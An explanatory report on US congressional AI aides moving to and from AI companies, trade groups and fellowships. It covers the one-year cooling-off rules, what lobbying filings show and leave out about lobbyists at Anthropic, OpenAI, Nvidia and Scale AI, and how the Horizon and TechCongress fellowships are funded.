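# The revolving door between congressional AI staff and AI companies' policy teams

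## What congressional AI aides do and what the law lets them do next

The revolving door is the movement of people between government jobs and jobs that try to influence government. Former US congressional aides now hold policy and lobbying jobs at artificial intelligence (AI) labs, chip makers, trade groups and think tanks, and some people have moved from such organisations into congressional offices.

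A former aide may legally work for any of these employers straight away. The law limits whom some former aides may contact for one year, and the limit is much wider for Senate aides than for House aides, even when their salaries and new jobs are the same.

### Personal, committee and leadership staff

Congressional aides are paid employees of a member's personal office, a committee or the party leadership. Those who cover AI draft bills and amendments, prepare hearings, including the witness list and the member's questions, and in practice decide which meeting requests the member accepts. Few aides work only on AI. A legislative aide in a personal office usually covers many issues and has deep expertise in almost none of them.

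About 12,000 staff work on Capitol Hill, and personal aides answer only to the one member they work for, according to AAFP's *Capitol Hill staff 101*, a primer from a family doctors' association. Committee aides owe their jobs to the committee's chairman or to its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party, and nominally serve all of that party's members on the committee. Leadership aides work for people such as the Speaker of the House. 80,000 Hours' *Congressional staffer*, a career guide, rates legislative jobs on committee and leadership staff as the best ones for having an impact. That rating is a judgment rather than a measurement, but it fits the way bills move, since most of the detailed work happens in committee.

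Aides also rely on outsiders for technical advice. Kornberg and Kinsella (2023), in *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress*, cite a 2016 survey in which 81 percent of senior congressional aides called access to high-quality, nonpartisan policy expertise very important, but only 24 percent were very satisfied with their access. The survey predates the AI boom and asked about expertise in general. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, lists lobbyists and industry associations among Congress's sources of technical advice, along with universities, think tanks and the National Academies. A former aide who works at an AI lab can supply this advice and also knows how a congressional office runs.

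### The AI Insight Forums

In 2023 Senators Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, two Democrats and two Republicans, formed the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. After three briefings for senators that summer, they hosted nine closed meetings in the autumn, called the AI Insight Forums. After the inaugural forum, the other eight covered innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, AI risks, and national security. More than 150 experts took part, from AI developers and hardware suppliers to labor unions and civil rights groups. The four senators moderated and invited all their colleagues and relevant Senate staff to attend.

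The group published the resulting policy roadmap in May 2024. It called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defense AI innovation, a target the senators took from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. It also supported funding for chip research and the government's AI Safety Institute. Much of the roadmap asked Senate committees to consider or develop legislation, which left a good deal of the follow-up to committee aides.

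The four senators who hosted the forums published the roadmap in their own names, but staff ordinarily prepare the guest lists, briefing notes and first drafts. The senators' aides were therefore well placed to learn who in the industry wanted what and which proposals had support, and some of those aides now appear in lobbying filings.

### The cooling-off period

A cooling-off period is a fixed time after leaving government when a former official or aide may not lobby certain former colleagues. The main rule for congressional aides is a criminal statute, section 207(e) of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. For one year after leaving, a covered aide may not knowingly communicate with or appear before certain people in Congress on behalf of anyone except the United States, with the intent to influence them on a matter where the aide wants official action. The Office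 of Government Ethics, which oversees executive branch ethics rules, notes in *18 U.S.C. § 207* that none of the section's restrictions bars anyone from accepting a job.

Congress brought its own staff under the statute in 1989 and widened the ban for senior Senate aides in 2007. *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws for Federal Personnel*, a Congressional Research Service history of these laws, describes the concern that officials will leave to "cash in" on inside knowledge and on their influence with former colleagues. It also presents the counterargument that overly strict limits deter good people from government service and cut off those already in government from private-sector experience.

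The statute covers only aides paid at a rate of at least 75 percent of a member's salary for at least 60 days in their last year on the job. Members earn $174,000, so the threshold is $130,500 a year, or $10,875 a month, as the House Ethics Committee's *The 2026 Outside Earned Income Limit and Salaries Triggering the Financial Disclosure* (2026) confirms. The Senate Ethics Committee uses the same figure. The threshold was the same in 2020 because members' pay has not changed, so if aides' pay rises, more of them will reach it. A temporary two-month raise can also bring an aide under the statute.

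| Last job in Congress | At or above $130,500, may not contact | Below $130,500, may not lobby |
|---|---|---|
| House personal office | The former boss and that member's staff | No restriction |
| House committee | The committee's current members and staff, plus anyone who sat on it in the aide's last year | No restriction |
| House leadership | Current House leaders and their leadership staff | No restriction |
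| Senate personal office | Every senator and every Senate employee | The former boss and that senator's staff |
| Senate committee | Every senator and every Senate employee | The committee's members and staff |
| Senate leadership | Every senator and every Senate employee | Leaders of the aide's own party and their staff |

The right-hand column for the Senate comes from a chamber rule, not the criminal code. The rule, reproduced in Budget Counsel's *Rule XXXVII Conflict of Interest*, applies to a former aide who registers as a lobbyist or joins an organisation that employs a registered lobbyist to influence legislation. It would therefore cover a former aide who became a policy adviser at an AI lab with its own lobbyists, even if the aide never registered.

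The Senate Ethics Committee's *Conflicts of Interest* says that lower-paid personal aides, including those who work on AI, should also avoid lobbying a committee for a year if they helped draft its bills or assisted at its hearings. Even an unpaid intern who has worked full-time for more than ninety days may not lobby the senator for a year.

The House has no comparable restriction on aides paid below the threshold. The House Ethics Committee's *Negotiations for Future Employment and Restrictions on Post-Employment for House Staff* (2024), the fullest official guide for House aides, gives the example of a lower-paid aide who resigns to become a lobbyist and may immediately lobby her old boss.

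The committee interprets "communication" broadly for former aides above the threshold. The term covers asking for a meeting on a client's behalf, even if the former aide will not attend, and making an unpaid call for a friend's charity. In many cases, it also covers sitting silently in a meeting. Think tank employees are not exempt, but employees of accredited nonprofit colleges are when they speak for the college. Roll Call's *How to Handle Having Former Staffer Friends* (2012), citing Senate guidance, reports that purely social contact is generally fine but that no bright line separates it from prohibited contact.

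### Two aides, one lab

Two hypothetical aides, Dana and Lee, each earned $140,000, left the congressional payroll on Friday, May 29, 2026, and joined the same AI lab the following Monday. Dana had worked in a representative's personal office and Lee in a senator's.

Until May 30, 2027, Dana may not call her old boss, or anyone on that representative's staff, on behalf of the lab. She may call the other 434 representatives and all 100 senators from her first day there. Lee may not call any Senate office, even those he never dealt with, but he may call any House office, including that of Dana's old boss.

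Both may also advise their new colleagues from day one. Lee can tell the lab's lobbyists which senators are persuadable, draft an amendment for them and help them rehearse the pitch. He may not attend the meeting, book it, or let anyone mention that the draft is his. The House Ethics Committee reasons that current officials cannot be swayed by a former aide's involvement if they do not know about it, but that reading does not bind the Justice Department, which enforces the statute. The Senate rule also supports allowing this work, since it defines lobbying as an oral or written communication. During that year, however, neither Dana nor Lee may help a foreign government or foreign political party influence federal officials, even in private.

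Change the details and the picture shifts. If Dana had worked for a House committee, she would have to avoid dozens of members instead of one. If both had earned $120,000, Dana could call her old boss on Monday morning, while Lee would have to leave his former senator's office alone for a year but could call the other 99. (That assumes he had done no substantive committee work, and that the lab employs a registered lobbyist.)

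### Job talks while still in Congress

An aide above the threshold must notify the chamber's ethics committee within three business days of starting to negotiate for a private job. In the House, negotiation begins once both sides show active interest in reaching an agreement, possibly before anyone mentions salary; sending a résumé does not count. In the Senate, it begins only after an offer, according to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Employment Negotiations and Recusal Quick Reference* (2020). A Senate aide could therefore go through several rounds of interviews with an AI lab before having to notify the committee, though the general ban on conflicts of interest applies throughout.

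Along with the notice, aides must recuse themselves, or step back from official work that involves the prospective employer. House aides must recuse themselves from any matter that poses a conflict of interest or appears to. Senate aides must do the same and also stop all contact with the prospective employer on issues of legislative interest to it. An aide who handles AI bills and is weighing an offer from an AI lab could have to step back from most of their work.

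### Enforcement

Violating section 207 can bring a fine and up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the violation is willful. Doug Hampton, a former chief of staff to Senator John Ensign, received a year's probation in 2012 for breaking the ban.

In May 2012, the Senate Ethics Committee told current senators and staff not to help former colleagues evade the rules, and to promptly report any contact they had reason to think was forbidden. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Senate Ethics Committee Issues Tough Guidance on Post-Employment Contacts* (2012), called the duty to report new and said it was disputed whether prosecutors could charge the senator or staff member who was contacted. The House Ethics Committee warns House members and staff that they may face criminal or disciplinary action.

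### What the public can see

Public Citizen, a watchdog group, notes that the Senate does not publicly disclose its aides' job negotiations or recusals, and House staff's filings on such talks are confidential too. The public therefore has no official record of when an aide working on an AI bill began talking to an AI company about a job.

The Secretary of the Senate keeps a public list of departing aides at or above the pay threshold. The Office of the Clerk's *What are Post-Employment Notifications?* describes the House equivalent, which gives each person's name, former office and the dates of the restriction, but not the new employer.

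The main official source of information on lobbying is the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, which requires lobbying firms and organisations with in-house lobbyists (employees who lobby for their own employer) to register and file quarterly reports. The Act does not restrict whom lobbyists may contact. Filings list the client, the issues, the lobbyists, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and the approximate sums of money, but not the individual members or aides contacted. Lobbyists must also disclose any covered position, meaning a government job of a specified kind that they held within the previous twenty years.

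Many people who work on policy do not have to register as lobbyists. The Act exempts anyone who makes no more than one lobbying contact, and anyone who spends less than 20 percent of their working time for a client or employer on lobbying over a three-month period. It also exempts organisations that spend little on lobbying. Lee spends his first year briefing the lab's lobbyists and contacts no officials himself, so he can do this work full time without being named in a filing.

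The Act and the cooling-off rules also use different tests, and the House Ethics Committee warns former aides not to confuse them. One phone call to a former boss on the lab's behalf would not make Dana a lobbyist under the Act, but during her first year it could be a crime.

### Reform bills

Recent proposals mostly target members of Congress. LegiStorm (2026), a company that tracks congressional staff, describes two from 2025. Senator Michael Bennet's ZOMBIE Act would ban members from lobbying and make former candidates close their campaign accounts before they lobby, but it would not change the one-year period for aides. By LegiStorm's description, a House bill from Representatives Joe Neguse and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would ban members from lobbying for life, tighten transparency rules and raise penalties. LegiStorm mentions no new limit for aides in that bill. Bennet's earlier Close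 the Revolving Door Act paired a lifetime ban on members with a six-year wait for congressional staff.

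## What lobbying filings show about AI labs, chip makers and former Senate forum staff

A single lobbying filing can leave out most of a lobbyist's past. Anthropic, the AI lab that develops Claude, named the same seven in-house lobbyists in its reports for the first and second quarters of 2026, but the second-quarter report on its own gives no sign that any of them had worked in government.

### How to read a filing

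Quarterly lobbying reports have one column for each lobbyist's covered positions and another for marking new lobbyists. In its first-quarter report, Anthropic (2026) marked Anthony Cimino, Benjamin Merkel and Justin Maturo as new and listed their past government jobs with dates. It left the covered-positions column empty for Mary Croghan, Leah Graham, Jared Powell and Brian Peters. The company's second-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2026) marks nobody as new and leaves that column empty for all seven.

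An empty space can therefore mean either that the lobbyist never held a covered position or that the company disclosed it earlier. To find out which, a reader has to check the filing that first lists the person as a lobbyist for that company. LegiList, a website that compiles filings, saves some of this work. Its Anthropic page shows that Powell was chief of staff to a Representative Lee until April 2025, although neither 2026 report lists that job. LegiList cuts long entries short, so the original filing is still worth finding.

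Companies also differ in how much of a lobbyist's job history they repeat in later reports. Nvidia (2026), the chip designer, gave full job histories for four lobbyists who were not new in its own first-quarter report. The *Lobbying Report* (2026) from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, covers the last quarter of 2025 and lists no job history for any of its four lobbyists. Someone comparing the two could wrongly conclude that Nvidia hires former officials and OpenAI does not.

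Even a complete entry takes some decoding. Part of Maturo's reads "DepCOS RepTran(Jan25Jan26)", which means deputy chief of staff to Representative Tran from January 2025 to January 2026. The column also lists only government jobs, so it is hard to tell whether a former aide moved directly from a congressional job to an AI-related employer or indirectly, after working somewhere else. If an aide spent six months at a law firm before joining a lab, the filing would show only a six-month gap.

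Third-party summaries need checking against the filings. Legis1, a site that tracks Congress and lobbying, reported in 2025 that Nvidia had recently hired Flynn Rico-Johnson from the office of Senator Amy Klobuchar, a prominent voice on technology antitrust. It took the hire as a sign that Nvidia expected more antitrust scrutiny. But Nvidia's filing shows that Rico-Johnson left Klobuchar's office in October 2018 and then worked for a Commerce Department agency, for Representative Matsui and for a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

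### The in-house teams

The table combines Anthropic's team for the second quarter of 2026, Nvidia's for the first quarter and OpenAI's for the last quarter of 2025. It also includes Rachel Appleton, who is not on Anthropic's 2026 lists. She was the company's first in-house lobbyist, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. The last two rows come from a first-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2026) that is apparently from Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models.

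| Company | Lobbyist | Last known job in Congress | Dates | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Justin Maturo | Deputy chief of staff, Rep. Tran | Jan 2025–Jan 2026 | Probably direct |
| Anthropic | Jared Powell | Chief of staff, Rep. Lee | May 2024–Apr 2025 | Probably direct |
| Anthropic | Benjamin Merkel | Legislative director, Sen. Murray | May 2019–Feb 2024 | Indirect, through the White House |
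| Anthropic | Rachel Appleton | Counsel, Senate Judiciary Committee | 2018–2021 | Indirect, through the Justice Department |
| Anthropic | Anthony Cimino | Financial Services Committee | Aug 2007–Feb 2012 | Indirect |
| Anthropic | Mary Croghan | House Judiciary Committee | Not given | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Brian Peters | Legislative assistant, Rep. Inslee | From Nov 2003 | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Leah Graham | None shown | – | – |
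| OpenAI | Matt Rimkunas | Deputy chief of staff, Sen. Graham | Not given | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Meghan Dorn | Senate Foreign Relations Committee | Not given | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Chan Park | General counsel, Senate Judiciary Committee | Not given | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Justin Oswald | Chief of staff, Rep. Meng | Not given | Unclear |
| Nvidia | Flynn Rico-Johnson | Deputy chief of staff, Rep. Matsui | Sep 2021–Jun 2024 | Indirect, through the FCC |
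| Nvidia | David Shahoulian | Chief counsel, House Judiciary Committee / Rep. Lofgren | Jan 2017–Jan 2021 | Indirect, through Homeland Security and Intel |
| Nvidia | Stewart Barber | Policy adviser, Sen. Chambliss | Mar 2010–Jan 2013 | Indirect, through the executive branch and Intel |
| Nvidia | Zachary Isakowitz | Legislative director, Rep. McCaul | Mar 2021–Oct 2023 | Indirect, through a chip trade group |
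| Scale AI | Jonathan Van Buren | Deputy chief of staff and legislative director, Rep. Houchin | 2023–2025 | Possibly direct |
| Scale AI | Ariel Marshall | Legislative director, Sen. Shaheen | 2015–2023 | Indirect, through the Energy Department |

Of the eleven people whose dates are complete enough to judge, eight moved indirectly. Maturo, who made the clearest direct move, left Tran's office in January 2026 and was lobbying for Anthropic by the end of March. If his House pay was above the threshold for the one-year cooling-off period, he is barred from lobbying Tran's office until January 2027 but may lobby everyone else in Congress. Powell left the House in April 2025 and was on Anthropic's team by the end of September, according to Legis1.

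Merkel spent twelve years in Senator Murray's office, where he rose from staff assistant to legislative director. He then served as a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025, a year before he first appeared in Anthropic's reports. Cimino left his committee job in 2012, nine years before Anthropic was founded.

These hires came as Anthropic's lobbying budget was growing fast. The company reported spending $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.56 million a year later, according to LegiList. It had four in-house lobbyists in the third quarter of 2025 and seven by early 2026. It spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

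None of the four former aides at Nvidia went there directly from Congress. According to Legis1, Shahoulian and Barber had lobbied for Intel, another chip maker, and Isakowitz for the Semiconductor Industry Association. They therefore already knew chip policy from the industry's side, and that experience may have mattered more to Nvidia than their years in Congress. The filing lists no covered position for Ned Finkle, the fifth member of the team.

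OpenAI's team is harder to classify because the job titles in the table come from Legis1, which gives no dates, and don't show whether anyone went straight to OpenAI. The team has also changed since the report for late 2025. In April 2026 the company hired lobbying and policy executives from Meta, TikTok and Google, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry's All-Out Influence Approach* (2026). If any of them once worked in Congress, their move to OpenAI would count as indirect.

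Companies filed their third-quarter lobbying reports in October 2026. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts the combined federal lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for the quarter, up 23 percent from the second quarter. The analysis covers spending and does not list the companies' lobbyists.

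### Outside lobbyists

AI companies also hire outside lobbyists, who work at law firms or lobbying firms and usually represent many clients. A firm must file a separate registration for each client, so one lobbyist's job history can appear on dozens of forms.

OpenAI's best-documented lobbying team is at the law firm Akin Gump. The firm's *Lobbying Registration* (2023) took effect on November 21, 2023 and names four lobbyists, three of whom had worked in government. Ed Pagano was chief of staff to Senator Leahy until 2011 and later worked in the White House. Casey Higgins advised Speaker Paul Ryan until January 2019. Reginald Babin was chief counsel to Senator Schumer.

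Higgins had left Congress almost five years before Akin registered to lobby for OpenAI. Like many outside lobbyists, she left government first and gained AI companies as clients later. Counting her as someone who left Congress for the AI industry would be misleading, even though OpenAI now benefits from her experience.

Nvidia has several such firms. According to Legis1, Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck registered ten lobbyists for the company, including Nadeam Elshami, former chief of staff to the House Democratic leader; John Reising, former deputy chief of staff to the Republican majority leader; and Alice Lugo, former chief counsel to Senator Bob Menendez. The Vogel Group's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) shows that Nvidia also hired that firm in August 2025, and that the firm's founder had been chief counsel to Senate Majority Leader Bill Frist. The form lists past jobs without dates,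 so it doesn't show how long ago anyone left Congress.

Anthropic has hired lobbying firms with ties to both parties. The Washington Examiner describes Aquia Group and Continental Strategy as founded by Republican lobbyists, and Tower 19 and Avenue Solutions as aligned with Democrats. In 2026 Anthropic added Ballard Partners, which has ties to President Trump, according to a press report reposted by the lobbying firm Mehlman Consulting. The same report put Anthropic's spending on outside lobbyists at $490,000 in the first quarter of that year, compared with $330,000 for OpenAI.

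### What the forms leave out

A company's lobbying filing can omit the person in charge of its lobbying team, because the duty to register depends on how much lobbying a person does. Curi (2026), in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, calls Chris Lehane the company's top lobbyist. He is not among the four people listed in OpenAI's report for late 2025, though his absence is not evidence of a violation.

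The forms also give little detail about the lobbying itself. The computer industry section of Anthropic's second-quarter report lists a dozen numbered bills, all seven lobbyists as working on that issue area, and contacts with the House, the Senate, the White House and the Commerce and Treasury departments. It does not show which lobbyists worked on which bill or what they asked for. Anthropic and Nvidia both lobbied in early 2026 on the AI OVERWATCH Act, which deals with export controls, but their reports do not show whether either company supported it.

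Companies also do not have to explain why they hired someone. The issue sections sometimes hint at a reason. Powell used to work for Representative McMorris Rodgers and, according to Legis1, has experience with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Anthropic's second-quarter report lists him as a lobbyist on energy and health care, which both fall within that committee's remit. This match could easily be a coincidence, because the report also lists Cimino on both issues, and the only past job Cimino disclosed was with the Financial Services Committee.

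Outside lobbying firms can be more candid about what they sell. Avenue Solutions, which Anthropic hired, advertises its "well-established relationships with Democratic Members and their staff on Capitol Hill", as quoted by the Washington Examiner. This is good evidence that the firm thinks clients will pay for contacts, but much weaker evidence that those contacts change what Congress does, or that Anthropic hired the firm for its contacts rather than its knowledge of procedure.

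### Former staff of the forum hosts

Four senators hosted the AI Insight Forums in autumn 2023, and filings or press reports link former aides of three of them (Schumer, Heinrich and Young) to lobbying for AI companies. But none of these records shows anyone working in a host's office during the forums and then leaving to lobby for an AI company.

Babin comes closest in time to the forums. He joined Schumer's staff as a counsel in 2017 and was chief counsel from 2020 to 2022, so he left before the forums began. Akin's registration to lobby for OpenAI took effect while the forums were under way and listed AI legislation and regulation as the subject. Babin would have known Schumer's office and many of its staff well, but nothing in the filing indicates that he had inside knowledge of the forums.

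Tony Samp, a former aide to Heinrich, was the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus. He later became head of the AI policy practice at the law firm DLA Piper, whose clients include OpenAI and the robotics company Boston Dynamics, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts*.

ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* names Samp as a lobbyist for OpenAI and lists his job as a senior policy adviser to Heinrich, without giving dates. A U.S. Senate record shows that an outside firm, apparently DLA Piper, registered to lobby for OpenAI effective January 11, 2024, soon after the last forum. That date shows only when the firm took on the client, so these records do not show whether Samp was still working for Heinrich when the forums took place.

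Van Buren, who held a series of junior jobs under Young from 2014 to 2019, now lobbies in-house for what appears to be Scale AI. The filing lists Young as a representative throughout, but Young moved to the Senate in 2017, so Van Buren probably spent some of that time in the Senate office. He then worked for three other Indiana Republicans in the House. He left Young's office well before the forums, and his more recent contacts are probably in the House.

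No one in these records lists a past job as an aide to Rounds. His staff may still have moved into unregistered policy jobs or to other firms. The filings also don't show which aides organised the forums, because a covered-position entry gives an office and a job title but not what the person worked on.

### Jessica Schumer's job at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI hired Jessica Schumer, Senator Schumer's daughter, to run its policy work and partnerships in the Northeast. Her connection to the forums is through her father, a host, rather than through work as a host's aide. She was chief of staff of the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama and most recently led Amazon's public policy work in New York, according to Curi. She joined Amazon in 2020, three years before the forums.

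Zilber (2026) suggested in a New York Post report, *OpenAI hires Chuck Schumer's daughter as Big Tech cozies up to Democrats*, that the hire could draw scrutiny because her father had helped lead the Senate's work on AI policy, including the forums. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks corporate influence on government, quickly criticized the hire. Burke (2026) argued in *Schumer's Daughter Imperils Potential Landslide* that the job threatened the Democrats' anti-corruption message. Ten days later, the group's Gyauch-Lewis (2026) described it in *What OpenAI Having Chuck Schumer's Daughter as a Lobbyist Tells Us* as another example of how closely powerful families in both parties are tied to large companies. A Common Dreams opinion piece with the same title (2026) added that hiring Democrats' relatives makes it harder for the party to oppose the industry credibly.

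These arguments are mainly about how the hire looks to voters, so they would still matter even if Jessica Schumer never discussed AI with her father and did nothing improper. OpenAI gave its public account before the criticism, when a spokesperson told Axios about three new state policy hires. The resulting article includes no comment from the company on the family tie. Another of the three, Caulder Harvill-Childs, came from Meta and had worked for the Republican speaker of Georgia's House, which suggests that OpenAI wanted political connections in both parties.

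The job concerns state governments, so it would not ordinarily appear in federal lobbying reports, but it could still affect national policy. Curi describes OpenAI's strategy as persuading large states to adopt similar AI rules, which would act as a national standard while Congress fails to pass one. Curi also reports that the company has already influenced New York's AI transparency law.

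## Moves the filings miss: trade groups, think tanks, fellowships and jobs in Congress

Lobbying filings can show an aide leaving Congress for an AI company, but not an AI company's engineer going to work in Congress. They also leave out policy staff who are not registered lobbyists. Job announcements, staff biographies and fellowship records fill part of the gap. These sources name only a handful of aides who joined outside groups, but they give good detail on technologists who went to work in Congress while a charity paid their salaries.

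### Aides at advocacy groups and trade groups

Doug Calidas, a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, has lobbied for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that works on AI governance. ProPublica's *Lobbying by AMERICANS FOR RESPONSIBLE INNOVATION* also lists three other posts with Klobuchar, two posts as a lawyer for Senator Joe Manchin, and two on the Senate Finance Committee. It gives no dates, so it is unclear whether he went straight from the Senate to ARI.

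The same page lists Satya Thallam, who was a senior counselor at the White House budget office and chief economist of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. If the page lists his jobs from newest to oldest, he left the Senate for the White House before joining ARI. This record does not include ARI's donors, so it does not show who funds the two former aides' work.

Trade groups get most of their money from member companies. Zachary Isakowitz worked at one, the Semiconductor Industry Association, before joining Nvidia. Kyle Bligen left his job as a policy adviser to Representative Juan Vargas for Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group, according to Axios' *Tech policy job news* (2024). The move appears to have been direct, but his new job covered digital assets and financial technology, not AI.

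Mike Kuiken left Senator Schumer's staff in 2024 after more than five years as his national security adviser. He worked for Schumer throughout the AI Insight Forums, which Schumer helped host and one of which dealt with national security. The Axios column reported that Kuiken was moving to the private sector and that Schumer had appointed him to a commission on US-China economic and security relations. It did not name his new employer, and nothing in the announcement links him to an AI company.

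Neither source names an aide who left Congress for a think tank's AI programme. Fellowships are one route between Congress and think tanks, since some fellows spend a year at each, in either order.

### How a fellowship works

Congressional fellows do much the same work as aides, but an outside organisation pays their salaries. They become congressional aides in the strict sense only when an office puts them on its own payroll. The two main programmes for AI are the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which also covers biotechnology, and TechCongress, which covers technology in general.

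Horizon selects fellows through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test, according to its call for the 2027 cohort in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*. Successful applicants train part-time from January to March, then spend April and May looking for a placement. They decide which offices to approach, and Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Most receive several offers and pick one. Horizon then pays them, while the host office supervises and directs their work.

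The standard base salary for Horizon fellows is $130,000. Senior fellows, a new category for people with about twelve years' experience or more, get at least $190,000, which is more than a member of Congress earns. In 2023, most fellows had a base salary of $105,000. Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot said that year that paying too much would attract people unwilling to work for government salaries afterwards (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2023).

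TechCongress asks applicants for two essays, a policy memo and an anonymised résumé, then holds two interviews, according to *Application & Fellowship Resources*, its guide for the 2025 cohort. Three weeks of orientation include visits to universities, civil society groups and technology companies. Fellows then interview with congressional offices for about three weeks.

TechCongress' *How to host a fellow* explains that an office can make an offer without clearing it with TechCongress, and that the fellow's supervisor never has to report back. Ethics rules bar the office from adding to the fellow's stipend. Under those rules, fellows also should not replace full-time employees, so TechCongress does not send fellows to the same office two years in a row.

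In both programmes, the organisation that pays the salary decides who is in the pool but does not assign anyone to an office. An office that wants free technical help has to choose from that pool.

| | Horizon | TechCongress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 cohort | 35 | 16 at orientation, 15 on the placement list |
| Earlier placements | More than 80 since 2022, in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks | 130 by late 2025, all in Congress |
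| Length | 12 months, with a possible second term | 10.5 months, or 13 for senior fellows |
| Corporate money | Says it takes none | Says it takes none |
| Cap on any one funder | None stated | 20 percent of the budget |
| Main conflict rule | Turns down donors who want specific policy outcomes | Each fellow signs a conflict-of-interest statement |
| Later jobs | Over 90 percent in full-time policy or government roles | About a third each in government, civil society and industry |

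The Horizon cohort figures come from a job advertisement, the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). Horizon is now the larger programme by annual intake, but most of its fellows go to agencies and think tanks. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

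TechCongress says it serves both parties equally. Its *Where They're Serving* lists eight of the 2026 fellows with Democrats, six with Republicans and one with the House Appropriations Committee, with no party given for the committee placement.

### Who pays for the fellows

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, incubated the Horizon fellowship and provided almost $3 million for its first class in 2022, while Zwetsloot ran the project. Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, gave Horizon another $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner.

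More recent money is harder to trace. The largest 2024 grants listed in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, are $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both organisations manage donor-advised funds, accounts through which individuals give to charity, so the original donors' names do not appear.

TechCongress relies on large, long-established foundations. The Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* page lists grants of $450,000 in 2023 and again in 2026. The Hewlett Foundation has also given it general support, and Civic Tech Field Guide's *TechCongress Congressional Innovation Fellowship* (2021) lists two Knight Foundation grants totalling $3.25 million. A cap on each funder's share of the budget makes it harder for any one funder to steer a programme, and Horizon has not announced one.

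The two programmes have some ties. Impala's grant data page *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE* lists a grant of about $240,000 from Horizon to TechCongress. TechCongress (2026) reports that fellows from both programmes attended the January 2026 event on Capitol Hill where it introduced its new cohort to congressional offices.

Horizon's conflict rule covers donors, while TechCongress's conflict statement covers fellows. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon refuses money from anyone who seems to want the fellowship to influence specific policies. The TechCongress statement covers a fellow's past, present and future activities, as well as the financial interests of a partner or dependents. A fellow who still held shares in an AI company would have to consider the TechCongress statement, but Horizon's donor rule would not apply to the shares. Fellows in both programmes also have to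 follow the ethics rules of the chamber where they work.

### Where fellows go next

TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of its 130 fellows, or about 27 percent, became full-time congressional staff. Five did so in 2025. Connor Sandagata became a policy adviser to Senator Cynthia Lummis, with a portfolio that includes AI, export controls and data centre permits. Rahul Hebbar joined the staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee to work on technology exports.

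TechCongress says in its guide that a third of fellows stay in government, a third go to civil society groups or think tanks, and a third return to industry in more policy-oriented roles. In a profile on a job board, it says that over two-thirds stay in the public sector. The two statements agree only if civil society groups and think tanks count as the public sector. Horizon's figure of over 90 percent covers "policy and government", an even broader category, so it does not show that Horizon keeps more people in government than TechCongress does.

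The one-third of fellows who went into industry matter most here, because they moved from a congressional office to a company's policy work. TechCongress does not say how many of them joined AI companies, and it names nobody who did in its recent placement and staffing announcements. But it estimates that dozens of former fellows have gone into industry, so it would be surprising if none worked for a company with an interest in AI.

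There is better evidence that fellowships in general steer people towards government. *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?*, a Harvard project by the People Lab, compared fellows with finalists who just missed out, using data on more than 2,000 applicants to four US programmes. Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to hold a government job in the following year, and a gap of varying size persisted for up to eight years. This comparison is more informative than a programme's own alumni figures because finalists are about as motivated as fellows.

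### The dispute over Horizon

In October 2023 Politico published an investigation of fellows whose salaries came from Open Philanthropy. Lazzaro (2023) summarised it for Fortune that month in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Politico found more than a dozen such fellows working on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young, three of the four forum hosts, each had a fellow who worked on AI or a closely related issue. Another fellow, in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, had worked at OpenAI immediately before joining Congress.

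The forums had begun a few weeks earlier, so these fellows were in the hosts' offices while the meetings were going on, though that does not establish that they helped run the meetings.

Politico also argued that Open Philanthropy had close ties to OpenAI and Anthropic and belonged to a network pushing Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks. Critics feared that this focus would distract Congress from rules that would constrain the companies sooner. Open Philanthropy did commit $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was still wholly a nonprofit, but Lazzaro gives no details of the tie to Anthropic. The critics' fear was a prediction about the fellows' influence, and Lazzaro's summary contains no example of a bill that a fellow changed.

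Lazzaro called the influence covert, but Open Philanthropy had published the names, biographies and placements of its first fifteen fellows, including one in Heinrich's office and another on a Senate Commerce subcommittee.

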